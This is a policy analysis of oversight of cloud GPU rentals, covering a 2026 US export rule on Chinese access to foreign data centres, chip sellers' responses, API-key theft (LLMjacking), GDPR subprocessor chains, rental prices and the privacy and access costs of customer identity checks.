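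This effort affects whether a supplier had "knowledge", which in US export law includes deliberate ignorance and awareness that something is highly probable. The neocloud has a good defence if it asks sensible questions and receives convincing forged documents, but not if it ignores monthly invoice payments from Shenzhen.

Many cases will fall in between. The reseller may refuse to name its customers but promise in writing that they use no more than 700 H100s on behalf of Chinese companies. The neocloud could accept the promise, ask an independent auditor to check it, or cancel the deal. A small neocloud that needs the business will be tempted to accept.

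The server builder that supplies the neocloud has less information and must decide earlier, because it has to judge what the data centre will be used for before it ships the servers. The neocloud may not have signed up any customers by then.

### How sellers and governments responded

Nvidia had begun to limit rentals to China before the rule appeared. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian account of Financial Times reporting from early November, says Nvidia told cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with companies unconnected to China. The limit applied to customers everywhere, not just in Asia. Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally and the company published nothing, so outsiders would struggle to check whether Nvidia enforced it.

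Once the rule was in force, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly went further than it did, telling neoclouds they wouldn't supply GPUs if any of the computing would go to Chinese companies. This comes from *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which relays a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources.

If a neocloud had 20,000 H100s at one site, Nvidia's quota would allow Chinese companies to use about 9,800 of them. The US rule would allow 757 without a licence, and the sellers would allow none.

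The sellers' position goes well beyond the law, but it makes commercial sense. A seller can't watch a data centre after delivery, so it can't tell whether a Chinese customer has grown from 700 chips to 800. If it insists on zero, it doesn't have to count chips. It also loses little by turning a neocloud away if other buyers are waiting. Banks made the same calculation when they closed accounts near the Mexican border, and here too it can exclude customers whom the law allows. A Chinese start-up that wants eight GPUs is far below the threshold, but a neocloud that depends on these sellers may have to refuse it.

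Before it allocates any chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of reporting by The Information, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. It can also take back chips if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published these terms.

The lists could partly connect records of where chips are with records of who uses them, because one company would hold both serial numbers and customer names. They also make it harder for Nvidia to claim ignorance. If a list names a plainly Chinese company that needs 2,000 GPUs, Nvidia has the knowledge that the rule refers to. But the lists can include only what the neoclouds know, and they may omit a reseller's customers. They also give Nvidia, which already decides which neoclouds can expand, a detailed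 view of those companies' business.

The market reacted within days. Stan reports that sellers have put thousands of B300s back on the market, many of them intended for data centres serving Chinese companies, and that Asian data centres are seeking American customers. This is early evidence that the rule has changed behaviour, although the sellers' own ban and the publicity around Megaspeed probably contributed. Each resale also adds a step to the chip's chain of custody.

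China has threatened countermeasures. The US has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A government in Southeast Asia could therefore be penalised for the conduct of a data centre it had never inspected. This gives Malaysia another reason to warn its data centres against dealing with blacklisted companies such as Megaspeed.

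US officials and their allies in Congress have welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The words "most advanced" matter because BIS has been willing since January to consider allowing sales of H200s to China. A Chinese company could now apply to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but its cloud provider would need a separate licence to rent the same company 1,000 older H100s in Osaka.

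### Does BIS have the authority?

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the data centre licence "a logical extension of existing controls". Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, so the bureau argues that such a company shouldn't get the same computing by logging in to someone else's chips.

Critics can point to BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, which treated renting out computing as outside export law. If Congress hasn't changed the law since, it is hard to see how BIS gained the power to restrict it. The Remote Access Security Act strengthens this objection, since the House would have had less reason to pass it if BIS already had the authority. The law firm Latham & Watkins says a widely perceived gap in BIS's powers helped the bill pass the House.

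BIS's argument is strong when a company ships new chips, because a shipment is an export under any definition, and BIS has long refused shipments because of what the buyer would do with the goods. Its argument is weaker when a Chinese customer signs up to use chips already in a foreign data centre, because the chips stay where they are under the same owner. BIS treats the new customer as a change in the chips' use, but a provider could reply that the chips are still used for cloud rental, as they were before.

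Even a strong argument might fail in court, because the 2018 export control statute exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency. IAPS supports a new law partly because it would secure BIS's authority over cloud computing. A later administration can also withdraw a regulation much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

The rule also makes statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Providers that relied on the old opinions have good reason to think they acted lawfully, but some may hesitate to apply for a licence by February because applying would reveal to BIS what they have been doing. BIS would get better information if it promised not to use honest applications to punish providers for rentals that the opinions allowed.

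### Can the rule reduce China's access?

The low threshold is a strength because it makes the rule hard to avoid by splitting up rentals. King's lowest estimate is that Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents. To keep that much computing below the threshold, they would have to spread it over about 885 unlinked data centres, which isn't realistic. They could keep some of their access this way, but they would need licences, American data centres or false ownership papers to keep most of it.

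The rule's main weakness abroad is false paperwork. It relies on providers and sellers to identify a customer's ultimate parent company, but it doesn't give them a public register of owners or any power to demand documents from a reseller's customers. It is most likely to stop Chinese companies that rent under their own names, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed. A company could evade the rule by renting through a Singaporean front company, but it would take a large risk if its whole business ran on chips that BIS could pressure the provider to switch off.

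The rule could also push Chinese companies towards smuggling. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had already surged to $2.8 million in early November, before the rule came out. Companies that can't rent will bid for smuggled chips, and higher prices make smuggling more profitable. The licences for five more countries are meant to make diversion harder, but they add work for an agency that already struggles to finish its inspections.

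In *AI Export Controls*, which discusses an early version of the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, the American Action Forum agreed that such controls would restrict adversaries' AI development but thought they would probably also limit innovation in the United States. The November rule targets foreign data centres, so it should have little direct effect on American developers, and some may benefit as Asian data centres look for new customers. American chip sellers have more to lose if the rule makes Chinese alternatives more attractive.

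The rule could also reduce US control over the chips Chinese companies use, because rented chips are easier to control than sold ones. If BIS refuses most data centre licences while approving sales to China, it will push Chinese companies towards the chips it controls least. If it approves some large rentals on condition that the provider names the users and reports how much computing they use, it could learn much more about Chinese computing than it knows now. Case-by-case review allows either policy, and providers will probably learn from the first decisions which one BIS has chosen.

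## What do consumers gain from oversight of cloud providers?

The November rule targets Chinese companies' access to computing, so a student who rents one GPU or a shopper who asks a chatbot about a refund gains from it only indirectly, if at all. Other kinds of oversight could benefit consumers more directly: control over their personal data, less crime, protection from dangerous AI models, and someone to hold responsible if they are harmed. Of these, only data protection has been enforced for years.

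### Personal data on rented chips

Suppose a patient in Lyon describes her symptoms to a clinic's chatbot. The clinic buys the chatbot from a software company, which runs it on a neocloud's GPUs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. The software company is a processor because it handles the data on the clinic's behalf, and the neocloud is a subprocessor.

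Article 28 of the GDPR passes data protection duties down this chain. The clinic may only use processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the software company needs the clinic's consent before it hires the neocloud. Thomas Helbing's *Processor (Article 4(8) GDPR)* explains that this consent can be specific or general. If it is general, the software company must still tell the clinic about plans to add or replace processors. The software company's contract with the neocloud must impose the same data protection duties as its contract with the clinic.

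If the neocloud fails in those duties, the software company remains fully liable to the clinic, so it has a financial reason to choose its subcontractors carefully.

Regulators interpret these duties strictly. In October 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that controllers should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor readily available, according to the Romanian authority's website, dataprotection.ro. Controllers need these details however low the risk is, though IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the risk can affect how thoroughly they check each company. According to the law firm Freshfields, controllers also need a description of what each subprocessor does.

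A clinic's patient can use the list of subprocessors that handle her data. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask the clinic who has received the data, and the EU's highest court ruled in January 2023 that she can normally insist on actual names. The list helps trace her data towards the chip that processes it, the reverse of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which trace a chip to its user. A reseller can refuse to tell a neocloud who its customers are, but a company that processes data for the clinic can't lawfully hide its subprocessors from the clinic.

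Many cloud and AI companies publish their subprocessor lists online. A typical list gives each company's name, country and task, but doesn't show which company handled a particular person's data. If the software company uses three neoclouds, the patient may learn all three names but not which one processed the data about her symptoms.

The right to object to new subprocessors is also limited in practice. The European Data Protection Board's 2023 report on cloud services in the public sector, which drew on investigations of about 100 public bodies, found that they struggled to negotiate with large providers. It recommended that they secure a meaningful way to object. A small clinic has even less bargaining power and may be able to object only by canceling the service.

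Enforcement can improve cloud contracts, but it is slow. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that the European Commission's contract for Microsoft 365 didn't adequately specify which personal data Microsoft could collect and why. EU institutions follow a separate law that closely resembles the GDPR. The supervisor accepted the Commission's corrections in July 2025, more than four years after opening the investigation.

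There is good evidence that data protection law produces lists of the companies in the chain and that regulators can force improvements. The evidence that controllers check every company listed is much weaker, and it is unclear whether the lists have made leaks rarer.

### Hijacked accounts

A three-developer company in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month. In February 2026, someone with a stolen API key ran up a bill of about $82,000 in two days, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses instead of logging in, and anyone who has it can spend the account holder's money. The developers said Google hadn't offered to reduce the bill.

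Security researchers call this crime LLMjacking, the hijacking of someone's access to large language models. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled multiple cases in 2026. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

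The thieves often resell the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs. A legitimate business would need to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover that bill.

The charges mount quickly because software makes the requests. In May 2026 an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through a hijacked account in two minutes before the service limited the traffic (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). Many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. Shivam's article summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that crime aimed at cloud systems, including password theft and cryptocurrency mining, rose 171%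 in the year to June 2026. Mandiant and CrowdStrike both sell security services and mostly see cases among their own clients, so their reports are good evidence of how the crime works but don't show how many victims there are.

Even specialists can miss unauthorised use of their accounts. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*). METR wasn't paying for the credits (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*), and it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information (METR, 2026).

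Small customers are less able to absorb such losses. On Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* concerns a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil, and a start-up in the same discussion feared that its bill would put it out of business. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer blames a key that was created for Google Maps in 2018 and could later also be used for Google's Gemini AI models. These are the customers' own accounts, and Google may dispute them.

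Identity checks would not have stopped these thefts. The tyre shop and METR were real customers and could have passed any check, and the thief used an account the provider already trusted. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid session tokens, the files that keep a user signed in. A thief with one can skip the password and the second login step.

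Some attackers don't need an account. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes criminals who search for AI servers left open to the internet, then sell access to them.

Stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks could make stolen accounts more valuable, because criminals who can't open an account have more reason to buy one. Export controls could have the same effect. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a group with alleged links to China of running AI models inside breached cloud accounts, where the companies that sell hosted models can't monitor its requests. To the cloud provider, this activity would look like a trusted customer using its own machines.

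Spending limits would have helped the victims much more. If the Mexican company's account had shut off at ten times its normal monthly bill, the company would have lost about $1,800, or somewhat more if the billing system was slow to update. Sugue also lists stronger logins and restrictions on what each key can do. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attacker switched on AI services that the victim had never used, so a provider could ask for a second approval before activating them.

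One part of KYC that does bear on this problem is Egan and Heim's proposal that providers keep watching for use that doesn't fit a customer's stated purpose. They propose this only for very large customers, but a 455-fold jump in a small company's spending is an even clearer warning sign, and the provider can spot it without knowing who owns the company.

### Fraud on rented servers

Identity checks are better suited to criminals who open their own accounts. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company based in the Philippines that bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud providers and sold them to criminals. The criminals used them to host fake investment websites. The Treasury linked Funnull to more than $200 million in losses reported by US victims, an average of over $150,000 each.

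Funnull was in effect a reseller. The security firm Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft, and that it kept acquiring new ones as the providers shut down the old ones. The fake websites needed only ordinary servers, but a fraudster could rent a GPU through the same kind of reseller.

A proper identity check might have made each new account slower and more expensive to open, and it could have given investigators a name to start from. But the large providers would still have been checking Funnull or its front companies, not the people running the websites. Identifying those people would have required Funnull to check its own customers, which it was unlikely to do because its business was serving criminals.

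Mexico's experience with mobile phones is a reason to doubt that collecting more names will by itself reduce fraud. Mexico made buyers of prepaid SIM cards register their identities in 2009 and repealed the requirement three years later. According to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, an official assessment found that registration hadn't helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was aimed at. GSMA isn't neutral, because its members bear the cost of registration. The comparison is also imperfect, because renting a server leaves more records than buying a SIM card.

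### Warning of dangerous AI models

The public safety argument concerns much larger customers. Because a frontier training run lasts for weeks, the provider can tell the government about it before the model is finished. Officials can then ask the developer about its safety tests and security and, if the law allows, order the provider to suspend the work. The public benefits if this prevents the release of a model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon.

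Egan and Heim add that officials could use the same information to check whether known developers are keeping their safety promises. If those promises became law, providers could ask for proof of compliance before supplying the chips.

Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers will use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. If a provider counts all the computing a project uses, the warning could come before the main training run is complete. Developers experiment before and between training runs, and Egan and Heim note that this can bring the total to two to four times what the finished model's training uses.

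The warning's main weakness is that it covers few actors, and governments already know most of them. Allison and Triolo observed in 2024 that most of the important AI companies in Europe and other democracies had already agreed to share detailed information about training with the US government.

Knowing who developed a model doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Allison and Triolo doubt that officials could judge the risks or decide how to respond using only the data that cloud providers collect. Officials would also need the legal power to delay a model and staff who can test it. Without both, they could do little with an early report.

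Some dangerous models would never trigger a report. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialised models trained with less computing power already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Their proposal also leaves open how to oversee the computing used to run a finished model. If someone downloads a powerful model and misuses it, the provider has no training run to report.

Nobody has tested the argument in practice. The US proposal of 2024 never took effect, and there is no publicly known case in which a cloud provider's report led a government to stop or delay a dangerous model. The idea could still have value, because disasters of this kind are rare and a useful warning system could run for years without producing evidence that it works. This one would also inconvenience only a handful of customers. But the argument for it is based on what might happen, unlike the argument for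 spending limits, which is based on bills that people have already received.

### Large customers or every account?

Everyday abuse uses very little computing. A fraudster who rented eight H100s for a month to run a model that writes scam messages would pay about $16,000 at October 2026 prices. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in that month. At that rate, the fraudster would take about 200 years to reach Egan and Heim's proposed threshold.

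Raising an alarm at a thousandth of that threshold would catch the fraudster after about two and a half months, but it would also flag many innocent start-ups. A rule that covers every account needs no threshold, but the provider then has to check everyone.

| Activity | Check on very large customers | Identity check on every account |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown company trains a frontier model | Likely to reveal it, unless the company splits the work | Gives a name, but not the size of the project |
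| A fraudster rents eight GPUs | Misses it | Gives a name, unless the papers are false |
| A fraudster uses a hosted model | Misses it | Helps only if the rule also covers hosted models |
| A thief uses a stolen key | Misses it | Names the victim |
| A reseller serves scammers | Misses it, unless the reseller is very large | Names the reseller, and the scammers only if the reseller checks them |

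Hosted models are an important gap in oversight of cloud providers, because a fraudster can use one for a few dollars without renting a GPU. The cloud provider would check the identity of the model company, but not of the people using the model. The model company is better placed to notice misuse because it can look at their requests, but a rule for providers of raw machines, like the 2024 proposal, wouldn't require the model company to check anyone.

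Egan and Heim would use both kinds of check. The thorough checks on large customers have a clear purpose and affect few people. The light checks on everyone else reach far more abuse, but they burden every honest customer to identify criminals who have every reason to lie. Light checks make most sense for accounts that criminals open themselves, where closing bad accounts quickly may matter as much as the original check.

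### Who pays after a harm?

A good custody record can show which company lost a patient's data or whose account launched an attack. Under the GDPR, the patient in Lyon can claim damages from a processor as well as from the clinic (Taylor Wessing, *GDPR Processor Obligations*, 2020). She has to show that a breach of the rules harmed her. If several companies share responsibility, she can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can recover the others' shares.

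So she doesn't always need to trace the whole chain. If the clinic is partly responsible, she can sue the clinic and leave it to argue with the software company and the neocloud. The custody record matters more to those companies because it helps settle who ultimately pays, but it becomes essential to her if the clinic did nothing wrong or has gone bankrupt.

A British case shows that regulators can hold a processor, a company that handles personal data for other organisations, responsible for a breach. In 2022 criminals broke into Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, through a customer account that had no second login step. They took data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who were receiving care. In March 2025 the UK's data protection regulator fined Advanced £3.07 million, its first fine on a processor. Fines go to the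 government, so the patients would have to claim damages separately. The case involved ordinary health software, and there is no well-known equivalent involving a neocloud.

Tracing has also identified people accused of LLMjacking. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group for using stolen customer keys to reach its hosted AI models and selling the access to others, who made abusive images. After a court let it seize a website the group used, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had its own investigators and lawyers and could search its own records. A tyre shop in Brazil has none of these advantages and would have little chance of collecting $14,000 even if it learned the thief's name.

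The shop's more practical dispute is with its provider. Usage logs can show that the requests came from an unfamiliar place or involved a service the shop had never used. But if the contract makes the customer responsible for all use of its key, the shop may still owe the bill even if it proves the theft.

US law limits credit card holders' liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so card companies have a strong reason to block suspicious payments. Cloud customers have no comparable general right. With a similar limit, a provider would lose money whenever it failed to notice a hijacked account, which would probably help small customers more than another identity check.

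## What does oversight cost consumers in price, privacy and access?

### Rental prices after the November rule

The first price change after the November rule was a 7% fall in the cost of renting Nvidia's B300, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Both figures come from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said neoclouds in Asia had lost the Chinese customers they were counting on and were trying to sell the spare capacity to Americans.

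The rule probably explains only part of the fall. BIS announced it just eight days before the second price, and Jain says prices had already been dropping in October. The B300 still cost 58% more than a year earlier, when it rented for $4.55. Another index showed the B300's price falling 5.7% in late November but the older B200's rising 4.7%, so any glut may be limited to particular chips. All these indexes are rough because most GPU rentals are private deals between two companies, as SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* explains.

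Demand was weakening for other reasons. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Anthropic returning chips and SpaceX cutting its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell generation by more than a quarter. Two days before the rule took effect, EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported that the research firm had lowered its forecast partly because leading AI developers were adding revenue more slowly.

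The resale of chips is better evidence that the rule affected the market. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC the surge in GPUs for sale came directly from the rule. One seller had told GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. But the reported "thousands" of B300s add little to supply. Even 9,000 would provide about as much computing power as 20,000 H100s, or about 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

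Prices on China's grey market rose instead. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that a B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million in late November, compared with the $2.8 million reported at the start of the month.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. That would rent about 40,000 B300s for five years at $7.19 an hour each, and is about 4% of the value of the leases that Anthropic alone had signed but not yet started. The total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and some delayed deals could go ahead if BIS grants licences. It also measures sellers' potential losses, and consumers may lose nothing if a neocloud rents the same chips to someone else.

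### Why prices can fall first and rise later

Suppose a data centre in Johor has installed 10,000 B300s and loses a Chinese customer that was going to rent 4,000 of them. The owner has already paid for the chips. Running each one takes perhaps 2 kilowatts, including cooling, or about 20 cents an hour if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting a chip out at $5 an hour is therefore much better than leaving it idle, and the owner will keep cutting the price until it finds customers.

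The owner of a planned data centre has to recover its full cost. If each GPU costs $60,000 including its share of the server, the hardware costs $1.37 an hour over five years of constant use, before interest, the building and staff. A rental price of $7.19 an hour is well above that, so a 7% fall in the price is unlikely to stop much construction, though a shortage of chips, licences or loans could.

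AI servers are now harder to get in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Korean report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes Nvidia's suspension as temporary.

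Southeast Asia's data centres depend heavily on outside finance. Companies build only 16% of them for their own use, compared with 48% in the US. Garcia Herrero (2026) notes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the hyperscalers in the US can draw on their own cash and the bond market. Lenders to a Malaysian data-centre landlord have to worry about whether its tenants will keep their customers.

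Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that investors in Johor have become choosier. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told the newspaper that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. The manager also said that operators reserve far more electricity than they need, because locking in a low price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

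Less building would reduce supply in a year or two. New B300 orders already take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, Stan reports, so chips that Asian data centres are offering cheaply today may be hard to replace. If demand recovers, renters could pay more than they would have without the rule. Higher interest rates would have a smaller effect. Two extra percentage points on a $60,000 loan would add $1,200 a year, or about 14 cents per GPU-hour.

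Compliance will add little to the price of large deals. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* explains that Chinese technology companies often own subsidiaries through frequently changing layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands. Untangling these layers might take an investigator weeks. But 1,000 B300s rent for $63 million a year, so even a $50,000 investigation would add less than 0.1% to the bill.

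### Do chip prices reach the people who use AI?

Someone who pays for an AI chatbot would barely notice a 7% change in GPU rental prices. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s produced about 14,800 tokens per second when generating answers. If that server cost the same to rent as eight H100s at October 2026 prices, generating a million tokens would cost about 41 cents. A person who received 1,000 answers a month, each 500 tokens long, would use about 21 cents' worth of computing, so a 7% price cut would save the chatbot company 1.4 cents a month.

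Models that reason at length before answering use much more computing. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the same person would use about $4.10 of computing a month, and the saving would be 29 cents. These figures leave out the cost of idle machines, processing the questions and training the model, so the real cost is higher.

Companies don't necessarily pass on even large changes in computing prices to consumers. The price of an hour on an H100 fell from as much as $8 in 2023 to about $2 in 2025, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. Subscribers got better models and different usage limits instead. If computing becomes more expensive, a service may cut subscribers off sooner or switch them to a smaller model instead of raising its price.

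People and small firms who rent GPUs directly are much more exposed to changes in rental prices. A start-up that rents eight B300s around the clock would pay about $44,000 for a 30-day month at $7.72 an hour each, and about $3,000 less at $7.19. A start-up with a long contract at the old price would not immediately benefit from the lower one.

### What identity checks collect

The 2024 US proposal would have made cloud providers collect information about foreign customers, such as contact details, payment details and internet addresses. An online shop might already hold most of this information, but a cloud provider also has records of when each customer used which machines, so it could link a verified legal name to months of someone's work.

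To identify its foreign customers, a provider has to check every customer. Customers can lie if they are simply asked their nationality. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since an American on holiday in Spain appears to be foreign and a criminal in Spain can appear to be American by using a relay server in Texas. Documents are more reliable, but if 100 of a provider's 1,000 customers are foreign, the other 900 have to prove they are American even though the rule doesn't apply to them.

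Customers may need a more sensitive document than they expect to prove they are American. An ordinary US driving licence doesn't show citizenship, and only about half of Americans have a passport. The proposal also counted permanent residents as American, so some people might have had to show an immigration card. Providers could have used other evidence, such as commercial databases, but these have errors and privacy problems too.

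Criminals have already stolen documents that companies collected for identity checks. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which must by law identify its customers, disclosed that criminals had bribed support contractors to copy customer records. The stolen records covered 69,461 people and included home addresses and images of some customers' passports and driving licences. The thieves wanted to impersonate Coinbase to trick customers into handing over money. Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairing the damage and reimbursing customers.

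That October, the chat service Discord said that intruders had reached a contractor's systems and may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. Neither company rents out GPUs, but a neocloud would have to store similar files and might have fewer security staff. If those files were stolen, customers couldn't change their dates of birth the way they can cancel a stolen credit card.

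### Government access to the records

Civil-liberties groups have long worried about what governments can do with records that companies have to keep. The American Civil Liberties Union joined a lawsuit against the US bank reporting law in the early 1970s, partly because it feared officials could use bank records to identify its members. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974 and ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional privacy right in their bank's records of their accounts.

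A 1986 law already lets US investigators use a subpoena to get a cloud customer's name, address, phone number, network addresses and payment details, without a judge's prior approval or notice to the customer. The 2024 proposal lists nearly the same details. Verified identities would expose both fraudsters and journalists hosting leaked documents, who have some protection today because a subpoena may turn up only a nickname and a prepaid card.

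Allison and Triolo warn that cloud KYC could give European privacy activists another argument for challenging transfers of personal data to the US. They recall the French backlash against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps US courts obtain data from servers abroad, and lasting European resentment over the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The threat is realistic because the EU's highest court struck down the legal arrangements for such transfers in 2015 and 2020. If that happened again, a small European firm that relies on an American cloud could have to move its customers' data at short notice.

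US officials could reply, as Allison and Triolo suggest, that the rules have a narrow target, since only a handful of foreign companies can afford to train the most advanced models. This is a good defence of the training reports, but it doesn't justify identity checks on every foreign account, however small. Supporters of those checks have to argue that they help prevent hacking and fraud, and the evidence that collecting names reduces crime is much weaker.

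### One H100, with and without a threshold

A programmer who rents one H100 for 20 hours, perhaps to train a speech model on a regional accent, would pay about $55. One H100 is about 0.13% of the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The table compares that rule with the 2024 proposal, which required identity checks for rentals of any size, and with the sellers' ban on Chinese customers that Stan describes.

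| Who rents one H100 | November 2026 rule | 2024 proposal | Provider under the sellers' ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freelancer in Ohio | Not covered | Provider has to establish that she is American | Can rent |
| A freelancer in Nairobi | Not covered | Full identity check | Can rent |
| A one-person company in Shanghai | Counts for 0.13% of the limit | Full identity check | Refused |

An identity check would take about $33 of staff time, or 60% of the freelancer's bill. The provider could recover that cost from a customer who stays for years, but someone who needs a GPU for one weekend would no longer be worth accepting. If the provider spreads the cost over all customers, regular customers pay for checks on people who open an account and never return.

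Small customers may still face questions under the November rule, because a provider may have to count all its Chinese companies' use together toward the threshold. But a provider could avoid asking if it rents few enough chips to customers it hasn't checked. Suppose a neocloud has 5,000 H100s. It rents 4,300 to large companies that it has confirmed aren't Chinese, and the other 700 by the hour. Even if every hourly customer were a Chinese company, their combined use would be below the threshold of about 758 H100s, so the neocloud wouldn't need to know who they were for this purpose. If it rented out 2,000 by the hour, it would need some way to separate Chinese companies from its other customers.

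### Who gets refused or delayed?

Cloud providers rarely publish how many customers they refuse, so most of the evidence on refusals comes from other online services. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed accounts it had linked to Iran and other countries under US sanctions. One belonged to an Iranian doctoral student at the University of British Columbia in Canada. Slack had relied partly on the internet addresses people had used, so it also closed the accounts of some who had only visited those countries. It apologised and restored accounts.

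GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019 to comply with sanctions. It restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after the US government gave it a licence. An Iranian student could have lost access to private projects for a year and a half. The sanctions were aimed at governments, but the restrictions affected people who had little to do with those governments' conduct.

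OpenAI's identity check for software developers is a closer comparison. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before they can use certain models through its API. One person's document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a freelancer who works for three clients could run into the limit without doing anything suspicious. OpenAI also says some organisations won't be eligible.

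Some people lack the documents that an identity check requires. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have valid documents but fail an automated check. In 2024 the US General Services Administration published a test of five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. Two worked equally well for all the demographic groups studied, but another wrongly rejected Black participants more often. A neocloud that picks a poor system may turn away an honest student.

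Small renters already face delays without any new law. New accounts at Amazon and Google often start with a quota of zero for the best GPUs, and customers have to request more and wait. The companies do this to prevent fraud and ration scarce chips. Neoclouds can also be hard for small firms to use. SemiAnalysis says most prefer to rent out large clusters for five years, because lenders want long contracts with customers who will certainly pay, while start-ups want shorter rentals. A one-day identity check is a small nuisance compared with being unable to rent suitable chips.

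The sellers' ban is more serious for the people it affects. A Chinese firm that needs one GPU is within the law, but it has nobody to appeal to, because the neocloud is following its supplier's terms and the supplier has no contract with the firm. No public count exists of how many small firms have lost access this way since November.

### Do the rules favour the largest providers?

Small providers find it harder to absorb fixed costs. Suppose a compliance office with a lawyer, two analysts and software costs $500,000 a year. A neocloud with 1,000 GPUs in constant use would have to charge an extra 5.7 cents per GPU-hour to cover it, about 2% of the October H100 price. A provider with 100,000 GPUs would have to add only 0.06 cents. The $33 identity checks don't put small providers at the same disadvantage, because a large provider has to do more of them.

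The large providers' advantage is much older than these rules. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a two-year cloud inquiry in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. In 2023, France's competition authority found that Amazon took 46% of revenue from cloud infrastructure and related platforms, and Microsoft 17%.

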